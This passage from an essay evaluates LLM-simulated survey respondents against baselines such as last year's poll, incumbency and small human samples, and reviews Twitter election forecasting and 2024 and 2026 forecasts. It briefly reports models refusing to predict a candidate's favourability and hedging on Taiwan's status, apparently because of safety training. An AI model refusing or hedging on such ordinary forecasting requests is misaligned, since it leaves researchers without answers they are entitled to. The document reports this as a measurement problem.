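Adding synthetic respondents reduced the gaps slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 humans, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the independent draws had almost reached 1. If the trend continued, the models would need at least 500,000 respondents per group. More respondents give each human more chances of a close match, but they do not remove the models' tendency to produce the wrong kinds of people.

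Kumagae and Kaneko also found that a published test of correlations could not detect the problem. The test compares demographic groups, for example by checking whether groups that are more religious are also more conservative. For the World Values Survey, independent draws scored 0.994, against 0.995 for two halves of the human data. The draws passed because the groups had the right averages, even though the answers within each group were unrelated. Researchers who claim that a silicon sample reproduces human correlations should therefore specify whether they mean correlations between groups or between individuals.

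### Results in favour

Some comparisons have gone well. In 2025 researchers compared GPT, Llama and Qwen models with a probability sample and found that the best answers, on questions about trust, were more than 90% accurate. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick did about equally well. The match was closest for people aged 45 to 59 and varied considerably between questions.

A model with accuracy above 90% is good enough for many purposes, but it may not be able to tell people apart. If 92% of people distrust an institution, a model that always answers "distrust" is right 92% of the time but wrong about everyone who trusts it.

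The same caution applies to digital twins. Park and colleagues report a normalised accuracy of 0.85 for twins built from long interviews. Normalised accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin gets right, divided by the share that the person repeats two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 0.85. This is a good result, and dividing by people's consistency is fair, because a twin cannot be expected to predict careless answers.

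Other twins have done much worse on a different measure. *Synthetic respondents*, another set of literature notes, lists a 2025 project by Peng and colleagues in which the correlation between twins and their humans averaged only 0.20 across 164 outcomes. The two teams built their twins differently and asked different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. But twins can score well on accuracy by giving answers that almost everybody shares, while a high correlation requires them to get the differences between people right. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that twins can predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes are related across a sample.

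Results in market research are similarly mixed. According to the same notes, synthetic consumers ranked personal care products with 90% of the reliability people show when they answer twice, but their ratings were too tightly bunched to measure how much people liked any one product. A company could use the ranking to choose the best of several shampoos, but could not rely on the ratings to estimate how many people would buy it.

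### Are group differences exaggerated or compressed?

Pew Research Center's study found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between groups, yet many researchers complain that simulated opinion is too uniform. In a question-and-answer page from May 2026, Pew wrote that AI estimates both stereotype groups and understate disagreement among the public.

Both can be true because the variance of a set of answers is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question.

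| | Group 1 says yes | Group 2 says yes | Topline | Variance between groups | Variance within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The model has turned a gap of 20 points into one of 80. It has also made each group far more uniform, with only one person in ten now disagreeing with the group's majority. On a yes-or-no question, the variance between groups and the variance within them always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the topline as a fraction. If the topline is right, any increase in the variance between groups must reduce the variance within them by the same amount. The average of a set of thermometer ratings doesn't fix their total variance, so a model can exaggerate party differences while the overall spread shrinks, as happened with some of Bisbee and colleagues' questions.

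This accounts for much of the apparent conflict, but some studies do find that differences between groups shrink. In October 2026, Rachel Banawa of the Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that studies how people use software, asked 604 people and 120 synthetic respondents a question about professional terminology. Both samples preferred terms containing "UX" (user experience), but the people used more than 50 different labels and the synthetic respondents about a dozen. Among the people, 44% of product managers used UX terms, compared with about 70% of the whole sample. Among the synthetic respondents, 93% of product managers used them, compared with 84% of the whole sample. The simulation therefore reversed the difference between product managers and the whole sample, as well as reducing it.

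A bias toward common answers can either exaggerate or shrink the gap between groups. Suppose a model gives every persona the majority answer of its group. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a measure, the simulated figures are 100% and 0%, and a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If the real figures are 80% and 60%, both simulated figures are 100%, and the gap disappears. Real models are rarely this crude, but a milder bias would distort gaps in the same directions. Exaggeration should then be more common on partisan questions, where the groups' majorities are often on opposite sides.

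Some exaggeration must have another cause. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that models inflated group differences on attitudes linked to identity by a factor of two to four. In the human data, the share of people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across political groups, but the model still treated politics as the main influence on the answer. It may have learned that politics divides Americans and applied this to a question where politics hardly matters. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also picked the wrong top group in half of the comparisons based on the General Social Survey and in 72% of those based on the World Values Survey.

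A researcher can't repair a silicon sample by shrinking every group difference by a fixed amount, because some of the differences are already too small and others point the wrong way. A researcher can check the differences directly by asking real people in the same groups the same question. With 100 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, which is small enough to expose an invented gap of 40 points but not one of 10. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 770 people in each group.

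## What a new method must beat

An accurate method can still be worthless if a simpler one is more accurate. After the 2010 US elections, Facebook announced that its data had predicted the winners of 74% of House races and 81% of Senate races. Metaxas and colleagues point out that such figures were not compared with the simple forecast that incumbents will keep their seats. Incumbents won 84.5% of the races they entered that year, even though voters were unusually discontented, and 91.6% in 2008. Over the years they have won about nine in ten, so 81% is a poor success rate.

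A mean absolute error (MAE) is just as hard to interpret on its own. In one of Verasight's studies, a model simulated the answers to 52 questions with a total of 305 answer options. Its MAE was 14.5 points. The true shares for each question add up to 100%, so the average option had a share of 17%. Guessing 0% for every option would therefore have given an MAE of 17 points.

### Six Senate races

Metaxas and colleagues used tweet counts and sentiment analysis to forecast six 2010 Senate races, and each method got three winners right. The table gives the Democrat's share of the two-party vote.

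| Race | Result | Tweet count | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 47.6% | 53.9% | 46.5% |
| Colorado | 50.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Nevada | 53.1% | 51.2% | 48.4% |
| California | 54.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% |
| Kentucky | 44.3% | 4.7% | 43.1% |
| Delaware | 58.6% | 32.1% | 38.8% |
| MAE (points) | | 17.1 | 7.6 |

Incumbents were running in Colorado, Nevada and California, and all three won. Tweet counts picked two of those three winners and sentiment picked one.

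The size of a method's error on vote share doesn't show whether it picked the right winner. Counting tweets picked the right winner in Kentucky but missed his share by almost 40 points, while sentiment analysis in California missed by only 6 points but picked the wrong winner.

The usual re-election rate may be too strict a standard here, because Metaxas and colleagues picked close races, where incumbents are more likely to lose than usual. Another baseline for close races is to predict an exact tie. Doing so in all six would have given an MAE of 4.1 points, lower than either method's. This baseline requires knowing beforehand that the races were close, but anybody who followed the polls knew that.

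### Repeating the last result

Incumbency predicts a winner but not a share of the vote. To predict shares, Gayo-Avello proposed assuming that every party will repeat its previous result. He calculated how accurate this would have been in each election the literature had covered.

| Election | Repeating the last result | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
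| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| US Senate, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Tweet counts had a lower mean absolute error than the baseline in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Their error was higher in Singapore and in both American cases, by 8 and 10 points in the American ones. Sentiment beat the baseline in three of four elections, but the Irish and Dutch versions used polling data. The third was the Senate races, where predicting ties would have been more accurate still.

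The Dutch tweet count is the best result in the table. An MAE below 1 point is easier to achieve where many small parties share the vote, but the previous election's result, used as the baseline, had the same advantage and its MAE was 2.38. Normalised tweet counts had an MAE of 1.33, still clearly better than the baseline, and Gayo-Avello rated the tweets competitive with polls. But a forecaster in 2011 could not have known that tweet counts would work in the Netherlands and fail in Singapore.

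The baseline has weaknesses, as Gayo-Avello acknowledges. It predicts no votes for a new party and can't handle a coalition that formed or broke up since the last election. These weaknesses make it easier to beat, so we learn more about a new method when it loses to the baseline than when it wins.

The published record may also make the method look better than it is. Researchers tend to report successes and leave failures unpublished, which Gayo-Avello calls the file-drawer effect. Suppose 40 teams try a method that beats the baseline half the time. If all 20 successful teams publish and only 5 of the others do, the published success rate will be 80%. Readers will then expect the method to work, and anyone with a negative result will have to explain what went wrong.

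It is hard to tell how much this affected the table. Gayo-Avello worked on both American studies, which set out to check earlier claims. Without them, the published score for tweet counts would have been three wins and one loss.

### What tweets added in House races

A fairer test for tweets is whether they improve a forecast that already uses obvious facts such as party and incumbency. Gayo-Avello describes a study of the 2010 elections that used the candidates' own tweets. A model with such facts picked 81.5% of winners, and adding the content of the tweets raised this to 83.8%.

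In *More Tweets, More Votes*, DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues (2013) made a similar comparison on a larger scale. They searched a random sample of about 3.6 billion tweets for the names of candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2010 and 2012. For each district, they calculated the Republican's share of the tweets that named either main candidate, then used regression to relate that share to the Republican's share of the vote.

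In the 406 contested districts of 2010, each extra percentage point of tweet share was associated with an extra 0.268 points of vote share, and tweet share alone explained 26% of the variation between districts. Adding incumbency, John McCain's 2008 share of the presidential vote in the district, CNN coverage and five demographic traits raised the variation explained to 92%, but reduced the figure for tweets from 0.268 to 0.022. At that rate, a candidate with all of the tweets would do only 2.2 points better than a similar candidate with none, while incumbency was associated with an 11-point advantage.

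Fabio Rojas, a member of the team, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the Twitter data had predicted the winner in 404 of the 406 races. Nagler, in *No, You Can't Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares*, replied that the paper's own graph contradicted this, because it showed many candidates who led in tweets and lost. He guessed that the number came from applying the full model to the same races the team had used to fit it. In that case, incumbency and McCain's vote accounted for most of the model's accuracy.

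Nagler doubted that even the full model could have called 404 races correctly, and the published coefficients support him. They imply that its predictions typically missed by about 5 points, enough to get more than two close races wrong. They also imply that removing tweets from the model would have reduced the share of variation explained by less than half a percentage point.

The association between tweets and votes remained statistically significant after the controls were added, and without them it was almost the same in 2012. DiGrazia and colleagues argued that tweets could supplement polls, especially in House races, which pollsters seldom survey. Even a very small improvement might be useful there, though the other data in the model are free and easier to collect.

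In *The Tweets-Votes Curve*, a post on his blog, Andrew Gelman observed that most congressional elections are predictable without tweets. He suggested reversing the analysis by using candidates' popularity to explain how much people tweet about them. One of the researchers found it unintuitive to predict tweets from a later vote. Gelman answered that the vote measures support that already existed during the campaign. On his reading, popular candidates attract tweets, so a forecaster who already knows who is popular learns little from counting tweets.

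### Last year's poll

A silicon sample must also beat cheaper methods, the most obvious of which is to reuse the result of the last poll that asked the question. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a company simulates the public's answers to five policy questions, and a large new survey then finds the true levels of support.

| Policy | True support now | Last year's poll | Silicon sample |
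|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| B | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| C | 35% | 34% | 41% |
| D | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| E | 57% | 54% | 52% |
| MAE (points) | | 2 | 5 |

The company can truthfully advertise an average error of 5 points, the right majority on every question and a correlation of 0.97 with the real results. But last year's poll, which the client could have looked up for free, has an average error of 2 points. The client probably also wants to know what has changed since that poll, and the silicon sample gets the direction of change wrong on policies A, B and E.

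Last year's poll would do badly if opinion had shifted sharply, so a simulation has the best chance of beating it on questions where that has happened. The poll is a hard baseline to beat if a company tests only questions on which opinion is stable. If the company reports no baseline at all, readers can't tell whether the simulation is any better than the old poll.

Morris and colleagues say their simulation was impressively accurate on Donald Trump's approval and the congressional vote, but add that there are already plenty of polls on both questions, so it is unclear what anyone learns from the simulation. It also relied on about 15,000 human interviews, which would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel.

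When nobody has asked the exact question before, the natural baseline is the topline result of the most similar question. A simulation of opinion on a new fuel tax, for example, should at least be more accurate than using the result of the last poll on the old fuel tax.

*LLMs as survey respondents* tests a version of this idea for individuals. Its baseline uses a program that measures how similar two sentences are, and picks the answer most similar to one the person has already given. It uses no information about people or the subject beyond those answers. The study compares this baseline with three current models on two surveys about new kinds of vehicle.

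All three models beat the baseline on a survey of attitudes to automated cars. On a survey about light electric vehicles, they had no clear advantage when given only a fifth of each person's answers (about four), but two of the three beat the baseline when given half. Only the first survey's data are public, so the models may have been trained on them. The baseline can't have benefited in that way, which makes it a useful check.

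### A small fresh sample

Another baseline is to ask a few people. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models' answers to the World Values Survey with human answers. The two differed significantly in 94% of 90 comparisons. Small, unrepresentative groups of people usually gave better estimates than the models, and some of the groups that did so had between 3 and 42 members.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turned this comparison into a measurement. For each of a set of questions that people have already answered, they take *k* simulated answers and calculate a confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus a margin of error), widened to allow for the model's faults. When *k* is small, the interval is wide and usually contains the human average. As *k* grows, the interval narrows around the model's own average and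 starts to miss the human one too often. The largest *k* before that happens, divided by the factor used to widen the interval, is roughly the number of people the model is worth.

On 385 questions from Pew's panel, GPT-4o did best of eight models, and its simulated answers were worth about as much as the answers of 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models simulated pupils' answers, none was worth more than about 20 pupils. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split question. Verasight's interviews cost about $4.50 each, so interviewing 58 people would cost roughly $260.

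These figures somewhat understate how well models can do. The interval has to contain the human average on about 95% of the questions, so a model's score depends largely on the questions where it does worst. Newer models have also come out since. But the method works for any model, and it gives the result in a unit that a client can price.

Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their real surveys and recorded how far each draw missed the full results. They used this error, the "sampling floor", as their standard. Their simulation came near it on Trump's approval and the congressional vote, but its average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. On an evenly split question, a random sample of *n* people misses by about 40/√*n* points on average, so a sample of fewer than 40 people would be expected to miss by 6.6 points.

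Real samples of 40 people are not perfectly random either, and a simulation is much faster. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget and deadline. If the deadline is an hour, there may not be time to survey 40 people, but the simulation can still be compared with last year's poll.

### A model trained on a few hundred people

To predict how individuals will answer a question, researchers can train an ordinary statistical model on people who have already answered it. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They also gave language models each person's demographic traits and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict the answers to 14 others.

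| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographic traits | 47.0% |
| Worst of three language models | 47.6% |
| Best of three language models | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions about their traits and answers. The one used here was trained on data from about 960 people and made predictions for the rest. The language models had no such examples, and Ku and colleagues consider it notable that the best one reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy.

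That figure is less impressive because the simplest baseline, always choosing the most common answer, reaches 80% of the random forest's accuracy. The random forest gained 11.7 points over that baseline and the best language model gained 5.5, slightly less than half as much. The language models' prompt also included the survey's results for the whole population on each question they had to predict, so anyone who can write that prompt already knows the toplines.

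The gap depended on the subject. The language models averaged 67% and the random forest 66% on which party would best improve welfare, but the language models averaged 23% and the random forest 56% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the language models hedge on such a sensitive issue.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* compared language models with a simpler method, a table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On the US General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best of four language models tied with it, and a regression trained on the same human data reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse. Giving partial credit for near misses did not reverse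 the result.

The language models did much better at reproducing the distribution of answers across the population, particularly when they gave a percentage for each option. Most buyers of simulated polls want this distribution. But the General Social Survey repeats many of its questions, so the previous round's results are again an obvious baseline.

These baselines need human answers to the question being studied, which silicon sampling is supposed to make unnecessary. Its defenders can fairly raise that objection when researchers need a quick answer to a new question. The objection doesn't apply to researchers who have already paid for a survey and want to fill in missing answers or add respondents, because they have the data to train a cheap alternative.

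### How well any method could do

A baseline shows the minimum a method should achieve, and people's own consistency gives an idea of the maximum. Park and colleagues divided the accuracy of their digital twins by this consistency. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares digital twins with both. Its baseline is 1,000 rounds of random simulation. To measure consistency, it had participants repeat 17 tasks, mostly classic tests of biased reasoning, and checked how well their first answers predicted their second.

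The rate at which people repeat their own answers is a good standard but not a strict limit. Suppose somebody gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Asked twice, they will give the same answer 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that always predicted their usual answer would be right 90% of the time. Dividing the model's 90% by the person's 82% gives a score of 1.10. A score of 1 therefore means that a digital twin predicts the person's next answer as well as their previous answer does, and a better twin can score higher.

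*Plausible but Not Valid* scores how closely simulated answers resemble real data. People's own real answers scored 0.89, a Gaussian copula fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the 37 language models scored between 0.59 and 0.81. The paper therefore recommends a statistical model, which is also cheaper to run, for working out how many people to recruit. It describes a language model as good enough for a pilot study meant only to find the direction of an effect.

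## Forecasts made before the event

A method can beat a sensible baseline on an old election and still fail on the next one. Researchers can check for this only by making forecasts before the result is known, and they have run few such tests of either Twitter forecasting or silicon sampling.

### Three ways to test a forecast

Suppose a researcher builds a model on the tweets and results from 300 House races in one year, then reports how many of those 300 winners it picks. That figure measures fit, which is how well the model matches the results it was built on. A flexible model can fit almost any results because it can learn coincidences, such as three winning candidates all having supporters who tweeted about baseball. The claim that Twitter data had picked the winner in 404 of 406 House races was probably based on fit.

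A stricter test is to build the model on 200 of the races and predict the other 100, which statisticians call held-out data. The baseball tweets would not help with those predictions. But all 300 races took place on the same day, under the same president. If voters that year were angry about a new health-care law, tweets about the law would predict defeat for candidates who supported it in the held-out races too, and the model would pass. The same tweets might not predict results two years later. To find out, the researcher has to use a model built on one election to predict the next.

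### From 2010 to 2012

Huberty, a political scientist at Berkeley, made such forecasts for US House races in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*. He searched Twitter every day from 1 September 2010 for the names of Democratic and Republican candidates, and collected about 260,000 messages on 313 districts. He removed spam and irrelevant messages, such as those about a sportscaster with the same name as a Californian candidate.

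He then replaced each candidate's name with a marker for the candidate's party, so that a phrase could mean the same thing in every district, and counted pairs of adjacent words. Such word-pair counts are a much older and simpler kind of language model than the ones behind chatbots. A combination of several standard machine-learning algorithms learned which word pairs were associated with a Democratic win.

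For 2012, Huberty released his code in advance and published daily forecasts before the vote. He departed from this plan once, to fix a programming error that had spoiled the last several days of predictions. The correction made the forecasts more accurate, so it can't explain their failure. The 2010 figures below come from held-out data, and the 2012 figures from the forward test.

| Seats | Races | Winners the model picked | Seats the incumbent party kept |
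|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Democratic-held | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 2010, Republican-held | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| 2012, Democratic-held | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012, Republican-held | 189 | 90% | 91% |
| 2012, new seats with no incumbent | 21 | 67% | – |

In Democratic-held seats, the model was 86% accurate in 2010 and 85% accurate in 2012, but its 17-point advantage over predicting that Democrats would keep every seat disappeared. Democrats lost almost a third of these seats in 2010, so a model that could identify the losers could improve greatly on that baseline. In 2012 they kept 90%. The baseline would have produced about 16 errors that year, and the model made about 24. The eight-seat difference is small, and the model might have matched the baseline in another year.

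Huberty could see why from the word pairs that influenced the predictions most. Many identified the incumbent, such as "congressman" followed by a candidate's name. Others were about the issues of the day, such as "4 hcr", which seems to be shorthand for supporting health-care reform. One of the most influential pairs was "vote 2010". In 2012, the words that identified incumbents were still useful because incumbents still usually won. But the model could no longer predict upsets from the words it had relied on before, even though the parties were again arguing about health care and public spending.

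He found the same pattern with simpler methods. One combined each party's previous vote share in the district with its share of tweets, and another combined previous vote share with the tone of the tweets. Both predicted the 2010 results better than the incumbency baseline did, but the 2012 results worse. In races that ended within 10 points, the method using tweet share picked 63% of winners in 2010 and 53% in 2012, little better than chance.

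In both cases the Twitter measure had a statistically significant association with the vote in 2010, after allowing for the previous result. Yet a model that used only the previous result forecast the 2012 vote about as well as one that also used the Twitter measure. A statistically significant association is unlikely to be due to chance in the data where it was found, but it may be too small to improve a forecast, or it may not last.

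### Later forecasts from social media

Huberty (2015), in *Can we vote with our tweet?*, concluded that every known method of forecasting elections from social media had failed when tested on elections that had not yet happened. He blamed the data more than the algorithms. He argued that social media do not give a stable or representative picture of the electorate, and that the messages contain too little information about their writers for researchers to correct this.

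That verdict may have been too sweeping for the years that followed. *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (Caballero, 2021) reviews several later successes. One team used tweets to predict, before the vote, that Indonesia's sitting president would win, but simply picking the incumbent would have given the same answer. A study of Pakistan's 2018 election predicted the parties' shares of seats with 83% accuracy from tweets, past results and approval polls. Another study, on the 2020 US election, had a reported average error of 1.52 points, and its authors claimed greater accuracy than the polls.

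Caballero's own method for 2020 combined polling averages with the tone of tweets and the attention they received, and was less accurate than the polls alone. Caballero considered the result inconclusive because there was little data, and thought it short-sighted to build such a model without polls. That is sensible advice for a forecaster, but following it means giving up the original aim of replacing polls.

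Caballero also cites a review by Skoric and colleagues of 437 estimates from 74 studies. They preferred to compare studies by *R*², the share of variation in the outcome that a prediction accounts for, and found an average of 0.62 for methods that combined tone with measures of attention. This average is weak evidence of accuracy, because if *R*² is the square of a correlation, a forecast that puts one party 20 points too high in every district can still have an *R*² of 1.

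### What a language model has already read

Language models add a problem that held-out data can't solve. A researcher can split an old survey in two, adjust the prompt on one half and test it on the other. This keeps the test half from influencing the prompt, but the model's training data may have included reports on both halves.

Such training-data leakage can happen without the model memorising any individual's answers. Newspapers report election results, analysts explain how each group voted, and academics publish tables from the surveys that other researchers later simulate. A model trained on reports that about nine in ten Black voters chose Joe Biden in 2020 can give the right answers for its Black personas without inferring anything about them. The totals would look the same if the model accurately represented how voters think. Verasight makes the same point about its own earlier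 studies, which, like most others, used outcomes the models could have seen in training.

Memorized results can make a model look more accurate in a back-cast than in a forecast, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's estimate gives 75% weight to the memorized result of the last election and 25% to its own inference, which is always 8 points too low. Party A won 50% in that election. The model infers 42%, so its back-cast is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 42 = 48%, a miss of only 2 points. In the next election, A wins 56%. The same model infers 48%, but the only result it has memorized is the old one, so its forecast is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 48 = 49.5%, a miss of 6.5 points.

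One way to limit the problem is to measure what the model has memorized. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, and some of its errors were within the range of those in late estimates by three Czech polling agencies. It also prompted the models for information they had retained about the election and measured the error in that information separately. If a model can produce the result without the personas, its accuracy with them proves little. Failing to produce the result doesn't rule out memorization, because a model may draw on information that it doesn't give when prompted.

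Another precaution is to use a model whose training ended before the election. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 only on the 2024 presidential election because the model's knowledge stops in June 2024. This is a demanding test, since Biden did not withdraw in favour of Kamala Harris until July. The precaution prevents the model from recalling the result, but anyone running GPT-4.1 after the election knows who won and can still choose the personas and prompts that give the best match.

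A forward test deals with both problems. (Researchers who simulate experiments can get much of the same protection by using unpublished experiments.) The prediction has to be public, or at least dated and impossible to alter, because a company that makes many private forecasts can later reveal only the successful ones.

### The 2024 presidential campaign

Aaru, which sells simulated polls, gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election in a public forecast on 2 November. On the eve of the vote, its simulation showed her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Donald Trump won all four states and the presidency.

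One election can't settle whether a forecast of 50.5% was good. A common way to score a forecast is to square the probability it gave to the outcome that didn't happen, so lower is better. Aaru scores 0.255, a coin toss scores 0.250, and Nate Silver's poll-based forecast, which gave Harris 48.2% on the same day, scores 0.232. The state forecasts were wrong, but the margins in those states were only about 1 to 3 points, and polls had also shown close races there.

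Cameron Fink, a co-founder of Aaru, told the news site Semafor that he was happy enough because the results were within the margin of error. A silicon sample has no margin of error in the usual sense, so the forecast could not have failed this test. Aaru has since taken down its forecast page. The company says its models have improved and still claims greater accuracy than polls, but the 2024 forecast does not support that claim.

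*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses a larger set of predictions, which researchers collected from language models almost every day during the same campaign. They asked each model to predict what percentage of voters in the exit polls would have a favourable opinion of a candidate. The paper compares nine models and set-ups with five national polls taken between July and October.

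All nine models overstated Harris's popularity. Their median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave estimates well above 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, typically 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on which poll was the benchmark. Estimates for Trump also varied much less between models.

Averaging the answers over a week did not remove the bias, and internet access did not consistently reduce it. Models with access changed their answers more often without getting closer to the polls. GPT-4o's estimate for Trump never changed. If a model repeats the same figure throughout a campaign, a match with one poll is not evidence that it tracks public opinion.

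Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of text about Trump, whereas Harris had become the candidate only months earlier. They also suspect that safety training had an effect. Some models refused to make predictions, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump, so the comparison includes only models that gave a number.

The result could not have influenced these predictions, but they are a limited test of silicon sampling. The researchers asked for a total and used no personas, and the models are now old. The prompt was also about people who would vote, while some of the polls covered all adults. That difference could account for a few points, but not for an estimate above 80%.

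### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Personas might have helped, and Verasight spent a year trying to make them work. In its first study, the models' estimates of Trump's approval rating and the congressional vote were off by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model, according to an excerpt in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). For the second study, the company switched to GPT-5, had it reason step by step, and added each person's turnout history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found no reliable improvement, and the estimate on immigration was off by 11.3 points.

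In the fourth study, published in June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best possible version. For each of their census-based personas, they had GPT-5.4 give the probability of every answer to 16 questions. These are some of the errors, averaged over the answer options.

| Question | Answer options | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 |
| Trump's job approval | 3 | 2.1 |
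| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 |
| Military operation in Iran as a use of tax money | 3 | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 |
| Considering a candidate from a new party | 5 | 10.1 |
| Taxes, spending and the deficit | 4 | 11.0 |
| Having heard about the US strike on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 |

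The error on the Venezuela question is large relative to the shares being predicted. With five options, the average share is only 20%, and the typical error was more than half of that.

Morris and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that the simulation works when the answer follows from a stable political identity. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the congressional vote, but much less of the variation in who has heard of a news event or how people would weigh spending against the deficit. Familiarity is a weaker explanation because it accounts for only part of the pattern. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, and the strike on Venezuela took place in January 2026, after the model's training had ended. But pollsters also ask often about deportation, where the simulation did badly, and less often about skilled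 immigration, where it did fairly well.

That also limits how much credit the language model should get for its two best results. The personas' party, ideology and past vote came from interviews with real people, and an ordinary regression on the same traits would presumably have done well on those questions too.

Even on political questions, the errors were larger within each party than overall. They averaged 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. The simulation put both parties' supporters closer to an even split than they really were, which shifted Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so the errors partly cancelled in the total.

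When the team added a news briefing to the prompts to help with questions about recent events, most answers got worse, because the model treated the briefing's picture of national opinion as an instruction for every persona and the personas became too alike. Results improved when the team had a model research each question and estimate the national result directly, then moved the simulated total halfway towards that estimate. But the model may have found published polls on the questions, so some of the improvement could be another kind of leakage, in which the model looks up the answer instead of reproducing it from its training data.

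### Fourteen Senate races

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a favourable test for simulation, which had done best on questions about voting. Verasight chose 14 competitive Senate races. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million population cells it had calibrated to the 2024 election result and to Pew's figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

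| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| RMSE after subtracting the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners picked | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row can be calculated from the first two, because the squared RMSE equals the squared average lean plus the variance of the remaining errors. For the synthetic forecasts, this gives √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods came from the larger lean, and the rest came from errors that varied between states.

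The synthetic forecasts did worse than the polls in a year when the polls were less accurate than usual. Morris (2026) found in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats did 3.5 points better than their polling averages across House, Senate and governors' races, the fourth-largest polling miss since 1998. He mainly blames the models pollsters use to predict who will vote, especially those that rely heavily on whether people voted before. People who voted in 2026 had favoured Harris by about 5 points in 2024, whereas the country as a whole had favoured Trump by 1.5.

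The same mistake may account for much of the synthetic forecasts' Republican lean. According to exit data that Morris quotes, 2026 voters who had chosen Harris backed Democrats by 97% to 2%, and those who had chosen Trump backed Republicans by 91% to 7%. At those rates, a forecaster who expected the 2024 electorate to return would have overstated the Republicans by almost 6 points, even if every persona's vote was correct. Verasight had calibrated its personas to the 2024 result, and its forecasts leaned Republican by 5.7 points. If the assumed electorate caused that lean, a better estimate of turnout might have fixed it, though a better language model would not have.

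It can't be the only fault, because the simulated votes were also wrong within groups. The synthetic respondents got the direction of most differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79 with a large survey of actual voters, but they understated the size of those differences. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are hardest to infer from their past. The method had also failed for independents in Argyle and colleagues' original study.

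With only fourteen races, chance alone would make each RMSE uncertain by about a fifth, or 1.6 points for the synthetic forecasts, even if the errors were independent. The actual uncertainty is larger because a national swing affects every state at once. The synthetic forecasts and the polls also differed by only one race in how many winners they predicted correctly. The test is good evidence that this simulation was no better than polls, but weaker evidence that it was worse.

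The returns were also preliminary, as of 5 November, two days after the vote. Late counting is unlikely to change the ranking, because a uniform shift would have to move every margin more than 7 points towards the Republicans to make the synthetic forecasts more accurate.

A more serious reservation is that Verasight sells surveys of people, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The team froze its forecasts and so could not adjust them afterwards, but a rival might have built the simulation differently. Companies that sell simulations can answer this by publishing dated forecasts of their own.

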